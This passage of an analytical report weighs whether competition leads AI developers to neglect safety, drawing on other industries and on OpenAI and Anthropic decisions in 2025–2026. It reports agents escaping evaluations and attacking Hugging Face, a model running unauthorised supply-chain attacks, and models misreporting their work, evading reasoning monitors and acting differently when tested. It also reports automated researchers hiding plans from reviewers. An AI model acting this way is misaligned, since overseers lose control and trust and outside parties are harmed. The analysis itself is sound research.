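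Neither study measures competition. A recession or an increase in fuel prices can also reduce profits, and a company can have many rivals and still do well. To estimate how competition affects accidents, an analyst would also need to know how much it reduces profits. The United States removed most economic regulation of its airlines in 1978. Rose, in a review, describes the fear that the airlines' good safety record had depended on that regulation. Her accident data show no rise in risk after 1978, but because the change was nationwide, there is no unaffected group of American airlines for comparison.

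Passengers care a great deal about safety, but Savage, in a chapter on the economics of airline safety, observes that airlines rarely compete openly on it and attributes this to market failures. One likely problem is that passengers cannot inspect an airline's maintenance. They may avoid an airline after a crash, but that is too late to prevent the mistake.

### Why the results differ

The three industries differ in several conditions that could determine the effect of competitive pressure:

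| | Vehicle inspection | Nuclear power | Airlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| What customers want | A pass, even for a faulty car | Electricity, whichever plant it comes from | A safe flight, though they cannot judge maintenance |
| Who bears the harm | Mostly people outside the transaction | The owner, through shutdowns, and the public in a disaster | Passengers, crew and the airline |
| Who checks | State auditors, who revoke few licences | A regulator that can shut down a plant | Federal inspectors |
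| Source of pressure | More nearby competitors | New owners selling in competitive markets | Lower profits |
| Result | More lenient tests | No clear deterioration, and possibly an improvement | More accidents at smaller airlines, according to Rose |

The comparisons within New York's inspection market are more informative than those across the three industries, which differ in too many respects to show which difference matters most. Within that market, the same stations with the same competitors treated some cars differently from others, so differences between stations can't explain the result. Leniency increased with competition when the customer was likely to leave and the cheating was easy to hide, but the effect was close to zero when either condition was missing.

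The studies also measure different parts of the example chain. A lenient inspection is poor safety work, so Bennett and colleagues test something close to link 1. Airline accidents and reactor malfunctions come later in the chain, and they would reflect a reduction in safety work only if the missing work would have prevented them, which is the claim in link 2. Rose had too little data on maintenance and training to examine safety work directly.

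### Which conditions AI development shares

Some of AI developers' customers want safety and others want leniency. A business may want a reliable system, but a user may switch to a more permissive competitor after a system refuses a request, as a driver might leave a garage that fails their car at inspection. People disagree about which kind of customer has more influence, and the studies of other industries cannot settle the question. Even customers who want safety can rarely judge the risk of losing control of a system, just as airline passengers cannot see maintenance records.

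The most important difference from nuclear power may be how neglect harms the firm. Poor maintenance that could contribute to a disaster also tends to stop a reactor, so its owner loses money long before any disaster happens. An AI system with a dangerous flaw may keep working well and earning money, though whether this is typical is disputed. The nuclear result is reassuring only if the flaws that lead to loss of control also cause frequent minor failures.

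Inspection is also harder to transfer to AI. Nuclear and aviation inspectors can draw on long experience of what goes wrong, whereas specialists still disagree about which tests would reveal that an AI system could escape control. In New York, competition had almost no effect on test results that were hard to manipulate, which suggests that the quality of a test matters as much as its existence. The New York results also suggest a risk in letting AI developers choose and pay the outside companies that evaluate their systems, because evaluators competing for this business would have the same reason to be lenient as the garages. Some American states avoid this problem by testing vehicles at government stations.

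The strongest reactions came from new inspection stations and small airlines, while frontier AI developers tend to be large. Size may protect a developer from a temporary lack of money, but Rose also attributes the safety of large airlines to close supervision, which a large AI company might not have. Even a well-funded new developer may resemble a new inspection station if it needs to attract its first customers.

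Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their game leaves out several features of real AI development: many competitors, regulation, concern for reputation and uncertainty about what each company can do. The game also limits the harm to the player who takes the risk.

No study of another industry provides a number for link 1. In New York, an additional competitor changed the outcome for about one in 100 cars that should have failed, while the invented figure for link 1 in the example chain was a difference of 40 percentage points. The two numbers measure different things, but the gap is a reason not to assume that a real effect must be large. Small effects are also hard to detect. Rose's data contained nearly 1,000 accidents, and the main estimate was still uncertain. Frontier developers have released far fewer systems than that, so an effect of similar size could exist without showing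 up in any statistical comparison.

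## What AI developers have done under competition

When there are too few cases for statistics, researchers can still examine individual decisions. In 2025 and 2026, the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote rules that let a rival's conduct or position affect their own precautions. This fits link 1 of the example chain, from competition to too little safety work. But both companies also stopped training or held back models even though a rival might have gained from it. This does not fit the simplest version of link 1, in which a company under pressure never slows down first.

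### How to study a single decision

Political scientists and historians use process tracing to explain individual events. The investigator lists the possible explanations, works out what documents or timing to expect if each were true, and compares this with the record. Evidence is useful if it is much more likely under one explanation than under the others.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company cuts the testing of a new model from six weeks to two. Either it feared a rival's launch or it had automated the tests, and an investigator at first considers these equally likely. An internal memo tying the new schedule to the rival's launch date has a 60 per cent chance of existing if the company feared the rival, and a 10 per cent chance if it did not. Finding the memo raises the probability of the competitive explanation from 50 to 86 per cent:

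0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.1) = 0.86

An interview in which the chief executive complains about competition is much weaker evidence, because executives say such things whether or not competition affected the decision. If the chance of such a complaint were 90 per cent when competition affected the decision and 80 per cent when it did not, the interview would raise the probability that it did from 50 per cent to only 53 per cent. Companies can also gain from blaming their rivals, because doing so excuses cuts to safety work and supports requests for rules that would bind the rivals too.

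Even the memo would not settle whether competition changed what the company did, since managers may discuss a rival and then do what they would have done anyway. Link 1 depends on what the company would have done with less competition.

When a company pauses or delays its work, the main explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
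| A safety or security incident | A stop soon after the incident, and a restart once the fault is repaired | A decision made before the incident |
| Pressure from employees | Resignations or internal complaints beforehand | No sign of dissent |
| Expected regulation | Changes that match a law likely to pass | A government that openly rejects such a law |
| A stock-market listing | Announcements timed for investors, at little real cost | A costly decision that the company disclosed to investors as a risk |
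| Interest in rules that burden rivals | Private lobbying for rules that rivals would find hard to meet | Private lobbying for weak rules |
| Less pressure from rivals, as link 1 implies | Restraint when the company is ahead or its rivals have slowed too | Restraint while a close rival is gaining |

### Rules that mention rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards the company requires for models with dangerous capabilities. Since April 2025, it has allowed OpenAI to adjust those requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

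Rodriguez (2026), in a podcast episode for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, cites this clause as an example of competitive pressure written into a company's own rules. However, OpenAI could have another reason for the clause, since strict safeguards on its system prevent less harm once criminals can use a rival's unprotected one. A company without rivals would have no use for the clause, but the clause's existence does not show that OpenAI has ever weakened a safeguard. If OpenAI had used the clause, there should be a public announcement.

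Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions committed the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is the clearest written evidence for link 1, because the condition makes the decision to pause depend on how close competitors are.

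Changes in the technology could also have been a reason to rewrite the policy, though they would not explain a condition about a competitor's position. According to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in September 2026 that such policies had focused on releasing finished models and that companies now needed to pay more attention to safety during development. The condition about a competitor also matches an argument that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recently made. The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, read Amodei's January 2026 essay as a commitment to racing because others would go ahead regardless.

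Developers' written rules don't fully predict what they do. Later in 2026, Anthropic delayed a training run even though, according to Amodei, American developers were rarely more than a few months apart.

### Reports of neglected safety work

Former employees can describe decisions that official documents leave out. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's team on the existential dangers of AI, resigned and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Quartz's *OpenAI's leaders say they'll 'keep elevating' safety* reports that OpenAI disbanded the team and gave its work to other research groups, and that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, promised to increase safety work to match the stakes of each new model.

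Leike had inside knowledge of OpenAI, but he complained about its priorities, and a company may put products before safety to earn revenue even without a close rival. His statement is therefore better evidence that OpenAI did too little safety work than that competition was the cause.

An April 2025 *Financial Times* report bears more directly on link 1. It said that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, and connected the cut to pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI ran the longer tests when it had fewer close rivals, but the tests had also changed since then. The report's sources for the cut were anonymous.

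Rodriguez makes a more serious accusation about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. She says that unnamed testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether the model was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. She also reports that Astra recognised about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists two outside evaluations of the model's alignment (how far it acts as people intend), one by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and one by Apollo Research.

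AISI's own statements support a narrower claim. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI tested Astra in a simulation before its release, with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model went outside the scope of its task and completed a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that others use. The figure was 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra often asked for permission first, and sometimes treated an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement as approval.

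AISI said the main limitation of its results was that Astra might have behaved differently because it noticed signs of the simulation. It also said that a full assessment would require finding kinds of failure that earlier models had not shown, which nobody yet had a reliable way to do. By this account, the tests could not establish that Astra was safe. These statements are not a judgement that OpenAI should have withheld the model even with its filters on, and AISI noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour.

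Even if the testers said what Rodriguez reports, the release supports link 1 only if OpenAI would have waited with less competition. Another month of the same tests might not have settled the matter, and a company without rivals would have faced the same uncertainty. But that company would have lost less by waiting for better methods because, as Rodriguez points out, rivals can use each week of delay to win customers, investors and researchers.

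### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved model

In July 2026, AI agents broke out of an OpenAI security evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI said that it then paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Brockman said in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* that OpenAI had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security.

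OpenAI stopped again in September. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* says that on 20 September an agent in training bypassed a restriction meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI ended the run about two and a half hours later. It reported the incident on 25 September and then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 three days before OpenAI reported the incident, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to keep going.

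The incident explains the timing of this pause well. OpenAI stopped training within days, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that training resumed only after OpenAI had cut off the models' internet access. Competition did not prevent OpenAI from stopping, but it may have affected how long the pause lasted. With fewer rivals, OpenAI might have trained more slowly and with more supervision from the start, or waited for more repairs before resuming. Internal discussions about the restart date would be the best evidence of whether competition affected the length of the pause.

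On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it had scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, says in Reuters' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight* that the model did not reliably stay within its authorisation or describe its work properly to users. OpenAI said the agent in the 20 September incident had used a different model, so the decision was not simply a consequence of that incident.

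A strict reading of link 1 predicts that OpenAI would have released GPT-6.1 anyway. But customers are likely to notice both faults Jain described. A business that lets an AI system work in its accounts needs the system to stay within its limits and report its actions accurately. Competition for customers could therefore have helped keep the model off the market, and OpenAI might have been more willing to release it if customers had nowhere else to go. A case involving a flaw that customers could not see would be a better test of link 1.

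### The release of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1. It published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) the same day, and the blogger thezvi quotes the card's main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released outside the company after rating its ability to improve AI systems as "High". It performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

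The reporting fault resembles one of OpenAI's reasons for shelving GPT-6.1. OpenAI may have lowered its standard because withholding a second model would have hurt it too much, as link 1 predicts. Alternatively, GPT-6.2 may have reported its work better than GPT-6.1, though not as well as GPT-6 Astra, and it may also have been better at staying within its authorisation. Results for all three models on the same tests would help decide between these explanations. If GPT-6.2 did no better than GPT-6.1 on the faults Jain described, the case for a lowered standard would be strong.

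OpenAI did some additional safety work before the release. After finding that users could more easily trick the model into answering high-risk requests, it adjusted which of these requests the model would refuse. It also said it had applied its strongest safeguards so far.

OpenAI's presentation of the model clearly reflects commercial rivalry. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better professional documents and frontier performance at lower cost, and Bloomberg reports that OpenAI claimed to outperform Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on one benchmark at a fraction of the cost. The release also came two days before Anthropic's shares began trading, but this is weak evidence that OpenAI hurried. If Anthropic had an important event, such as a launch or funding round, every two weeks, every possible release date would fall within a week of one.

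### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic also suspended some work after incidents. In July 2026, it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during its own security evaluations, according to Help Net Security. In a post of 31 August, the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

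In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the whole industry to slow down. Amodei gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face suggested that a more capable group of agents could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, but Amodei left limits on pace to coordination between companies and governments. He argued that coordinated pacing would let developers take time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage. This fits link 1, since Anthropic did alone what would slow it only a little and asked for an agreement on the rest.

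In late November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Its main purposes were to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

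UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to working on safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees were to follow. Smaller-scale research continued, which would make up for part of the delay.

Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one group of models and moved on to later stages, as it would have done anyway.

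TechTrenches also provides the best evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic had already disclosed it in its 26 October prospectus, where false statements carry legal risk, so it made the decision at least five weeks before the essay. The company told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining by more than a month, and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. It said the delay was to protect against theft. That protection also has commercial value, because a competitor could use stolen weights, so even a company that cared only about its market position might have accepted some delay.

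The timing of Anthropic's slowdowns also fits link 1. By 26 October OpenAI had suspended its own most advanced training, and a developer loses less by slowing down when its main rival has slowed down too. Anthropic had earlier held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. According to TechTrenches, Amodei later wrote that this had probably used up a large part of a lead of several months. In both cases, Anthropic slowed down when doing so would hurt its competitive position least. This does not show that its managers chose the timing for that reason, since safety concerns might have led to the same decisions at the same times. A delay while a close rival was gaining would be stronger evidence against link 1.

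Later on 30 November, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which describes competition as a source of progress and choice, and a protection against concentrated power. UA.News reports that they also propose flexible limits on how far AI may surpass humans, and want common safety standards so that a careful company does not lose out to careless rivals. This argument for common standards is a company's own statement of link 1. But a company that wanted rules to bind its rivals would make the same argument whether or not competition had reduced its safety work. OpenAI had also just shown that it could pause without common standards.

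The industry kept releasing new models despite the delays. ANI's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a *Washington Post* report that both companies continued to release advanced models after calling for a slowdown. According to TechTrenches, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay and two more models on 9 November.

WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At twice the speed, a company that made no progress for six weeks would still make about 77 per cent more progress in a year than before. A company can therefore delay training and still have less time for safety work on each advance.

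### Other explanations for the restraint

Pressure from employees may have contributed. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned shortly before the September essay and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto lists his resignation among the events that prepared the public for Amodei's message. But the recent security incidents could have prompted both the resignation and the essay, without one causing the other.

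Amodei also writes that competition for staff can improve safety. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, this effect offsets some of the risk that competition creates. The evidence is his own experience, and he has an interest in presenting Anthropic's success as good for the industry.

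Expected regulation is a weaker explanation. Mills (2026) reports in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that President Donald Trump insisted in September that he would not slow AI down. The companies therefore had little reason to expect a strict federal law soon, although state laws or a later Congress might still affect them.

A stock-market listing could encourage either speed or restraint. Mills argues that OpenAI and Anthropic need to keep improving their models to justify their valuations. TechTrenches suggests that warnings about danger help companies to raise money, and lists several warnings that appeared close to a launch or a financing event. Because a listing could explain both kinds of behaviour, its influence is hard to test. The suspicion that Anthropic invented the delay to impress its new shareholders is hard to reconcile with the prospectus, which presented the delay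 as a risk.

Anthropic's share price doesn't settle the question either. The shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the essay, according to WPXI, but investors already had access to the prospectus. Some funds also had to buy the shares because an index provider was including them from that day's close, according to TechTrenches. By the time it released GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI had postponed its own listing until the following year, so an imminent listing cannot explain that release, although the company was raising money privately.

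UA.News reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to gain control of regulation. If Anthropic mainly wanted rules that burden its rivals, its private lobbying should favor such rules. TechTrenches describes a draft bill that Anthropic promoted in Congress and that leaked in October 2026. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a court to stop a model, and only if the model posed an imminent danger of causing over $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring over 50 people. The draft would also have overridden some state rules.

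These provisions would have placed a light burden on everyone, including Anthropic, which fits a wish to avoid strict regulation better than a plan to burden rivals. In November Amodei asked for tougher rules, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more powerful model to help build its successors. TechTrenches objects that such rules burden a large company less than a newcomer. The economist Alex Tabarrok, cited by UA.News, doubts that Anthropic is using regulation to burden rivals, because companies usually win control of regulation slowly and out of public view. A voluntary delay also burdens only Anthropic, so a wish to influence regulation would explain it only if the company hoped the sacrifice would make its proposals more credible.

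### Chinese developers

American companies also cite Chinese competitors as a reason not to stop. Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restrictions on advanced chip sales to China and stronger protection against model theft. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By that estimate, a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead.

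Others disagree about how much this pressure should matter. Alberto thinks China is too far behind for Amodei's proposal to threaten the American lead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, considers the lead far too short. He believes that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, which would probably require an agreement with China. He recommends that American companies pause as soon as possible to show that they are serious. Alberto also quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance. This suggests that an American slowdown might not persuade China to follow, but it is not evidence of what Chinese developers do.

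There is less direct evidence about their safety work. Rodriguez notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in early 2025 that rivalled the best American ones, reportedly using a fraction of the computing power. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body, tested DeepSeek's models with a common technique for getting round safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models in the test.

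This evidence of weaker safeguards comes from an agency whose government regards China as a rival. It does not show that competition weakened them, because DeepSeek also differs from American developers in its resources and in the laws it must follow. Repeated tests of a single Chinese developer would avoid some of these differences and could show whether its safeguards get weaker as its rivals get closer. More tests are becoming available, including a safety evaluation of DeepSeek by Concordia that thezvi mentioned in December 2026.

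## Neglect of safety research: how it is measured and what more would do

Link 2 of the example chain, from too little safety work to the release of a dangerously flawed system, holds only if more work would have prevented the release. Public debate tends to focus instead on the small share of AI research that goes to safety. Estimates of that share differ several-fold, depending on what counts as safety and whose research is included. Whether more safety research would help depends on how hard the remaining flaws are to find, which even an exact figure would not measure.

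### Safety's share of published research

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research group at Georgetown University, counts AI papers worldwide. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that about 2 per cent of AI research published between 2018 and 2023, or some 45,000 articles, concerns safety. Safety research roughly quadrupled over those years, but AI research as a whole grew too. ETO used a machine-learning model to find articles on a wide range of topics linked to safety and security, and warns that the model sometimes includes articles wrongly. The count omits articles published only in Chinese and all unpublished work, which includes much of what developers do internally.

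Other definitions are narrower. CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, also from Georgetown, covers research on "unintended behavior in AI systems". By that definition, a paper on preventing model theft would probably not count as safety research.

The share also depends on whose papers are counted. Semafor reported ETO's earlier figure of 2 per cent for the world, but 5 per cent for American authors between 2017 and 2021. At three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), safety papers rose from 0.3 per cent of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026, based on a language model's sorting of titles and abstracts. These conferences publish only a small and selective part of the field, so comparing their 2026 figure with ETO's does not show how much safety's share of all AI research has grown. The rise within the conferences is more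 informative, although some authors may have started to describe similar work as safety research.

A single share also doesn't show which kinds of safety research people do. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that companies concentrate on alignment and pre-release testing, and neglect how systems behave after release. Link 2 mainly concerns research before release, so a shortage of safety research overall doesn't necessarily mean a shortage of the kind relevant to link 2.

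An individual developer's publications are a poor guide to how much of its research effort goes to safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* finds a clear fall in safety's share of Anthropic's published research, but acknowledges that safety's share of all its research may not have changed. Anthropic's product teams may just have started to publish more.

### Researchers and funding

Stephen McAleese estimated in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that the equivalent of about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety. About 600 of them did technical work and the others worked on subjects such as policy, so including non-technical work almost doubles the total.

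The staff moves that Anthropic announced when it postponed pretraining were large by comparison. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that dozens of staff had already moved to safety projects, mostly from teams that train and run models, and that more than 100 others were to follow, including some senior technical leaders. The second group alone equals at least a sixth of McAleese's 600 technical workers. But the projects include security and monitoring as well as alignment, and not everyone who works on them is a researcher. Anthropic also said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. These fixes make it harder to steal a model but do not show whether the model is dangerous.

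Funding for safety research is hard to add up because the same money can be counted more than once. For example, OpenAI contributed to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research led by the UK government's AISI, and a philanthropic organisation helped administer the grant. Separate tallies of company, government and philanthropic funding could each include this contribution.

### What 20 per cent of computing can mean

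OpenAI's statements about computing power show how much the definition of safety work can matter. In July 2023 the company promised to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years, to aligning AI much smarter than humans. A year later, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI*, Altman described the promise as at least 20 per cent for "safety efforts across the entire company". The later wording could include routine testing of current products, which the earlier wording did not.

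Neither wording shows how much computing power researchers received. When Jan Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. Five people familiar with the team's work supported his account, according to Fortune (2024).

The same percentage appeared again in August 2026, but it measured something different. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports the extra computing needed by a new system for monitoring OpenAI's models. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that this is 20 per cent on top of the computing used by the monitored activity, not a fifth of OpenAI's chips, budget or researchers. Detectors that use little computing scan a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more capable AI agents, so the overhead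 varies with the workload.

In September 2026 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told *MIT Technology Review* that the company had moved between 5 and 10 per cent of its computing resources from training to safety work, including monitoring, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026). This is only the amount moved, so safety's total share before or after the change cannot be calculated from it.

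Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has 100 units of computing power and spends 3 on alignment research, 4 on testing models before release and 5 on monitoring. Safety's share is 3 per cent if only alignment research counts, 7 per cent with testing and 12 per cent with monitoring as well. If the monitored activity uses 25 units, the developer can also say that monitoring adds 20 per cent to the computing power that activity needs. If it had recently moved those 5 units from training, it could report shifting 5 per cent of its computing power towards safety without having done any more research. According to Altman, as quoted by thezvi, OpenAI did put computing power into alignment research as well as monitoring.

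### A direct test of additional research

Measures of effort cannot show whether more effort would make AI systems safer. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether it would by having an AI system, Claude Opus 4.8, do the research. Five copies worked in parallel on one fault in a small open model. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, received a score, and then tried again, for up to 48 hours.

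The experiment covered ten faults:

- agreeing with users who are wrong (sycophancy);
- obeying harmful requests that users have disguised (jailbreaks);
- following instructions hidden in documents or other data (prompt injection);
- seeking power;
- deception;
- making claims that a source does not support (hallucination);
- social bias;
- revealing private information;
- exploiting a stand-in for a goal instead of doing what the user wants (reward hacking);
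- concealing uncertainty.

Chen and colleagues measured each fault on three to five standard tests, or benchmarks. The score on each benchmark was how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result the training closed, so a model that improved from 60 to 80 per cent would score 0.5. They combined the scores with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. Closing half the gap on each of two benchmarks gives 0.5, whereas closing 90 per cent on one and 10 per cent on the other gives only 0.3. They also rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

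A model can learn to pass particular tests without changing its behaviour more widely. Chen and colleagues therefore hid one benchmark for each fault from the automated researchers, and also ran simulated conversations designed to provoke the fault. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method improved on the original model's score on the hidden benchmark, and the methods chosen for further testing did better in almost all the conversations. Training against only one benchmark did not produce improvements that carried over.

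These improvements did not remove the faults. In two side experiments on sycophancy, for example, the complete system closed only 23 and 29 per cent of the gap.

For comparison, 28 people with experience of AI safety research each spent up to eight hours developing an idea for fixing one of the faults. Their ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. The conditions favored the automated methods, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts and probably owed part of its score to luck. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

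Two of the three named researchers worked on the study through Anthropic, which makes Claude, but they have published their code and benchmarks so others can check the results. The study is good evidence that more research can reduce a fault once somebody has defined it and built several tests for it. This kind of work may also become cheap, since each automated researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for each person.

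### Known and unknown flaws

The automated researchers started with a description of the flaw and the names of the benchmarks that would measure it. Nobody can write that description for an unnoticed flaw. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that without a benchmark, their system has no score to improve. If companies release dangerous systems because they overlook flaws, getting better at repairing known flaws will prevent few of those releases.

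Some flaws are hard to notice because they are rare. If a model does something dangerous once in a million uses, a company that tests it 1,000 times has about a 0.1 per cent chance of seeing it happen. After release, ten million uses would produce about ten cases.

Other flaws may appear only when an AI system works on its own for days. An automated researcher that could otherwise test an idea every hour or so would then get only a few attempts a week. Chen and colleagues worry that safety will improve more slowly than capability because developers can more easily get quick feedback on capability.

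Automated researchers may also hide problems. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the automated researcher had rerun the same model hoping for a luckier score, and in others it had tried to hide a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods the study reported came from these attempts. But the automated researchers were not trying hard to avoid detection, and a more determined one might tamper with the scoring.

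Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the next generation's faults from those of earlier generations, and building tests automatically from a few examples of a newly discovered fault. Both would help uncover unknown faults, but the second still needs somebody to notice the first examples.

### Whether the methods work on stronger models

A method that works on today's models may fail on the more capable ones that link 3 is about. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as those they were developed on. Even these larger models were much less capable than the best models of the time.

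In a further experiment, closer to the frontier, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 brought the early version's alignment score to 65 per cent using only about 2,400 training examples. The released model scored 72 per cent. The early version had already received some alignment training, so Sonnet 5 was not responsible for its whole score. The score also covered only the same ten faults, and nobody tested whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

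Fixing one fault can make another worse. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 paper reporting that consistency training, which teaches a model to respond the same way to differently worded requests, reduces sycophancy and jailbreaks, and a 2026 paper which found that this training can strengthen a model's existing undesirable tendencies. For this reason, they had Sonnet 5 work on all ten faults together and rejected any solution that made one of them significantly worse.

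Evidence on whether OpenAI's newer models are better aligned is mixed. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, discusses the difficulty of keeping increasingly capable models aligned. Punto Informatico's summary of the essay, *OpenAI consiglia di rallentare lo sviluppo dei modelli AI*, reports that GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But in AISI's simulation, Astra carried out a forbidden supply-chain attack more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. Both findings may be correct, because a model can behave better on most tests and worse on a particularly dangerous one. Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment well enough to continue at full speed.

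### Safety research that makes AI more capable

Some safety research also speeds up AI development. Training models on people's ratings of their answers, for example, began partly as alignment research and helped to make chatbots commercially successful. Suppose a new method reduces the chance that a release is dangerous from 10 to 8 per cent, but lets a company make 13 releases in the time it used to take to make 10. The expected number of dangerous releases in that time rises from 1 to 1.04.

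This objection does not apply equally to all safety work. Monitoring, for instance, uses computing power that could otherwise go to training. Even where research improves both safety and capability, it may bring the capability gain forward by only a few months, because competitors would soon have made the same discovery.

A related objection is that apparent progress on safety may only be progress in capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave each of many language models a single score based on its results on capability benchmarks, then compared these scores with the models' results on safety benchmarks. On several safety benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, more capable models almost always did better. A company could therefore build a larger model and present its higher score as an advance in safety, which Ren and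 colleagues called safetywashing. On other safety benchmarks, such as one for dangerous knowledge, more capable models did worse.

A benchmark can still be useful if its scores correlate with capability. If more capable models make fewer false statements, users benefit whatever the cause. But such improvements would happen without any safety research, so they are weak evidence that more of it is needed or that it works.

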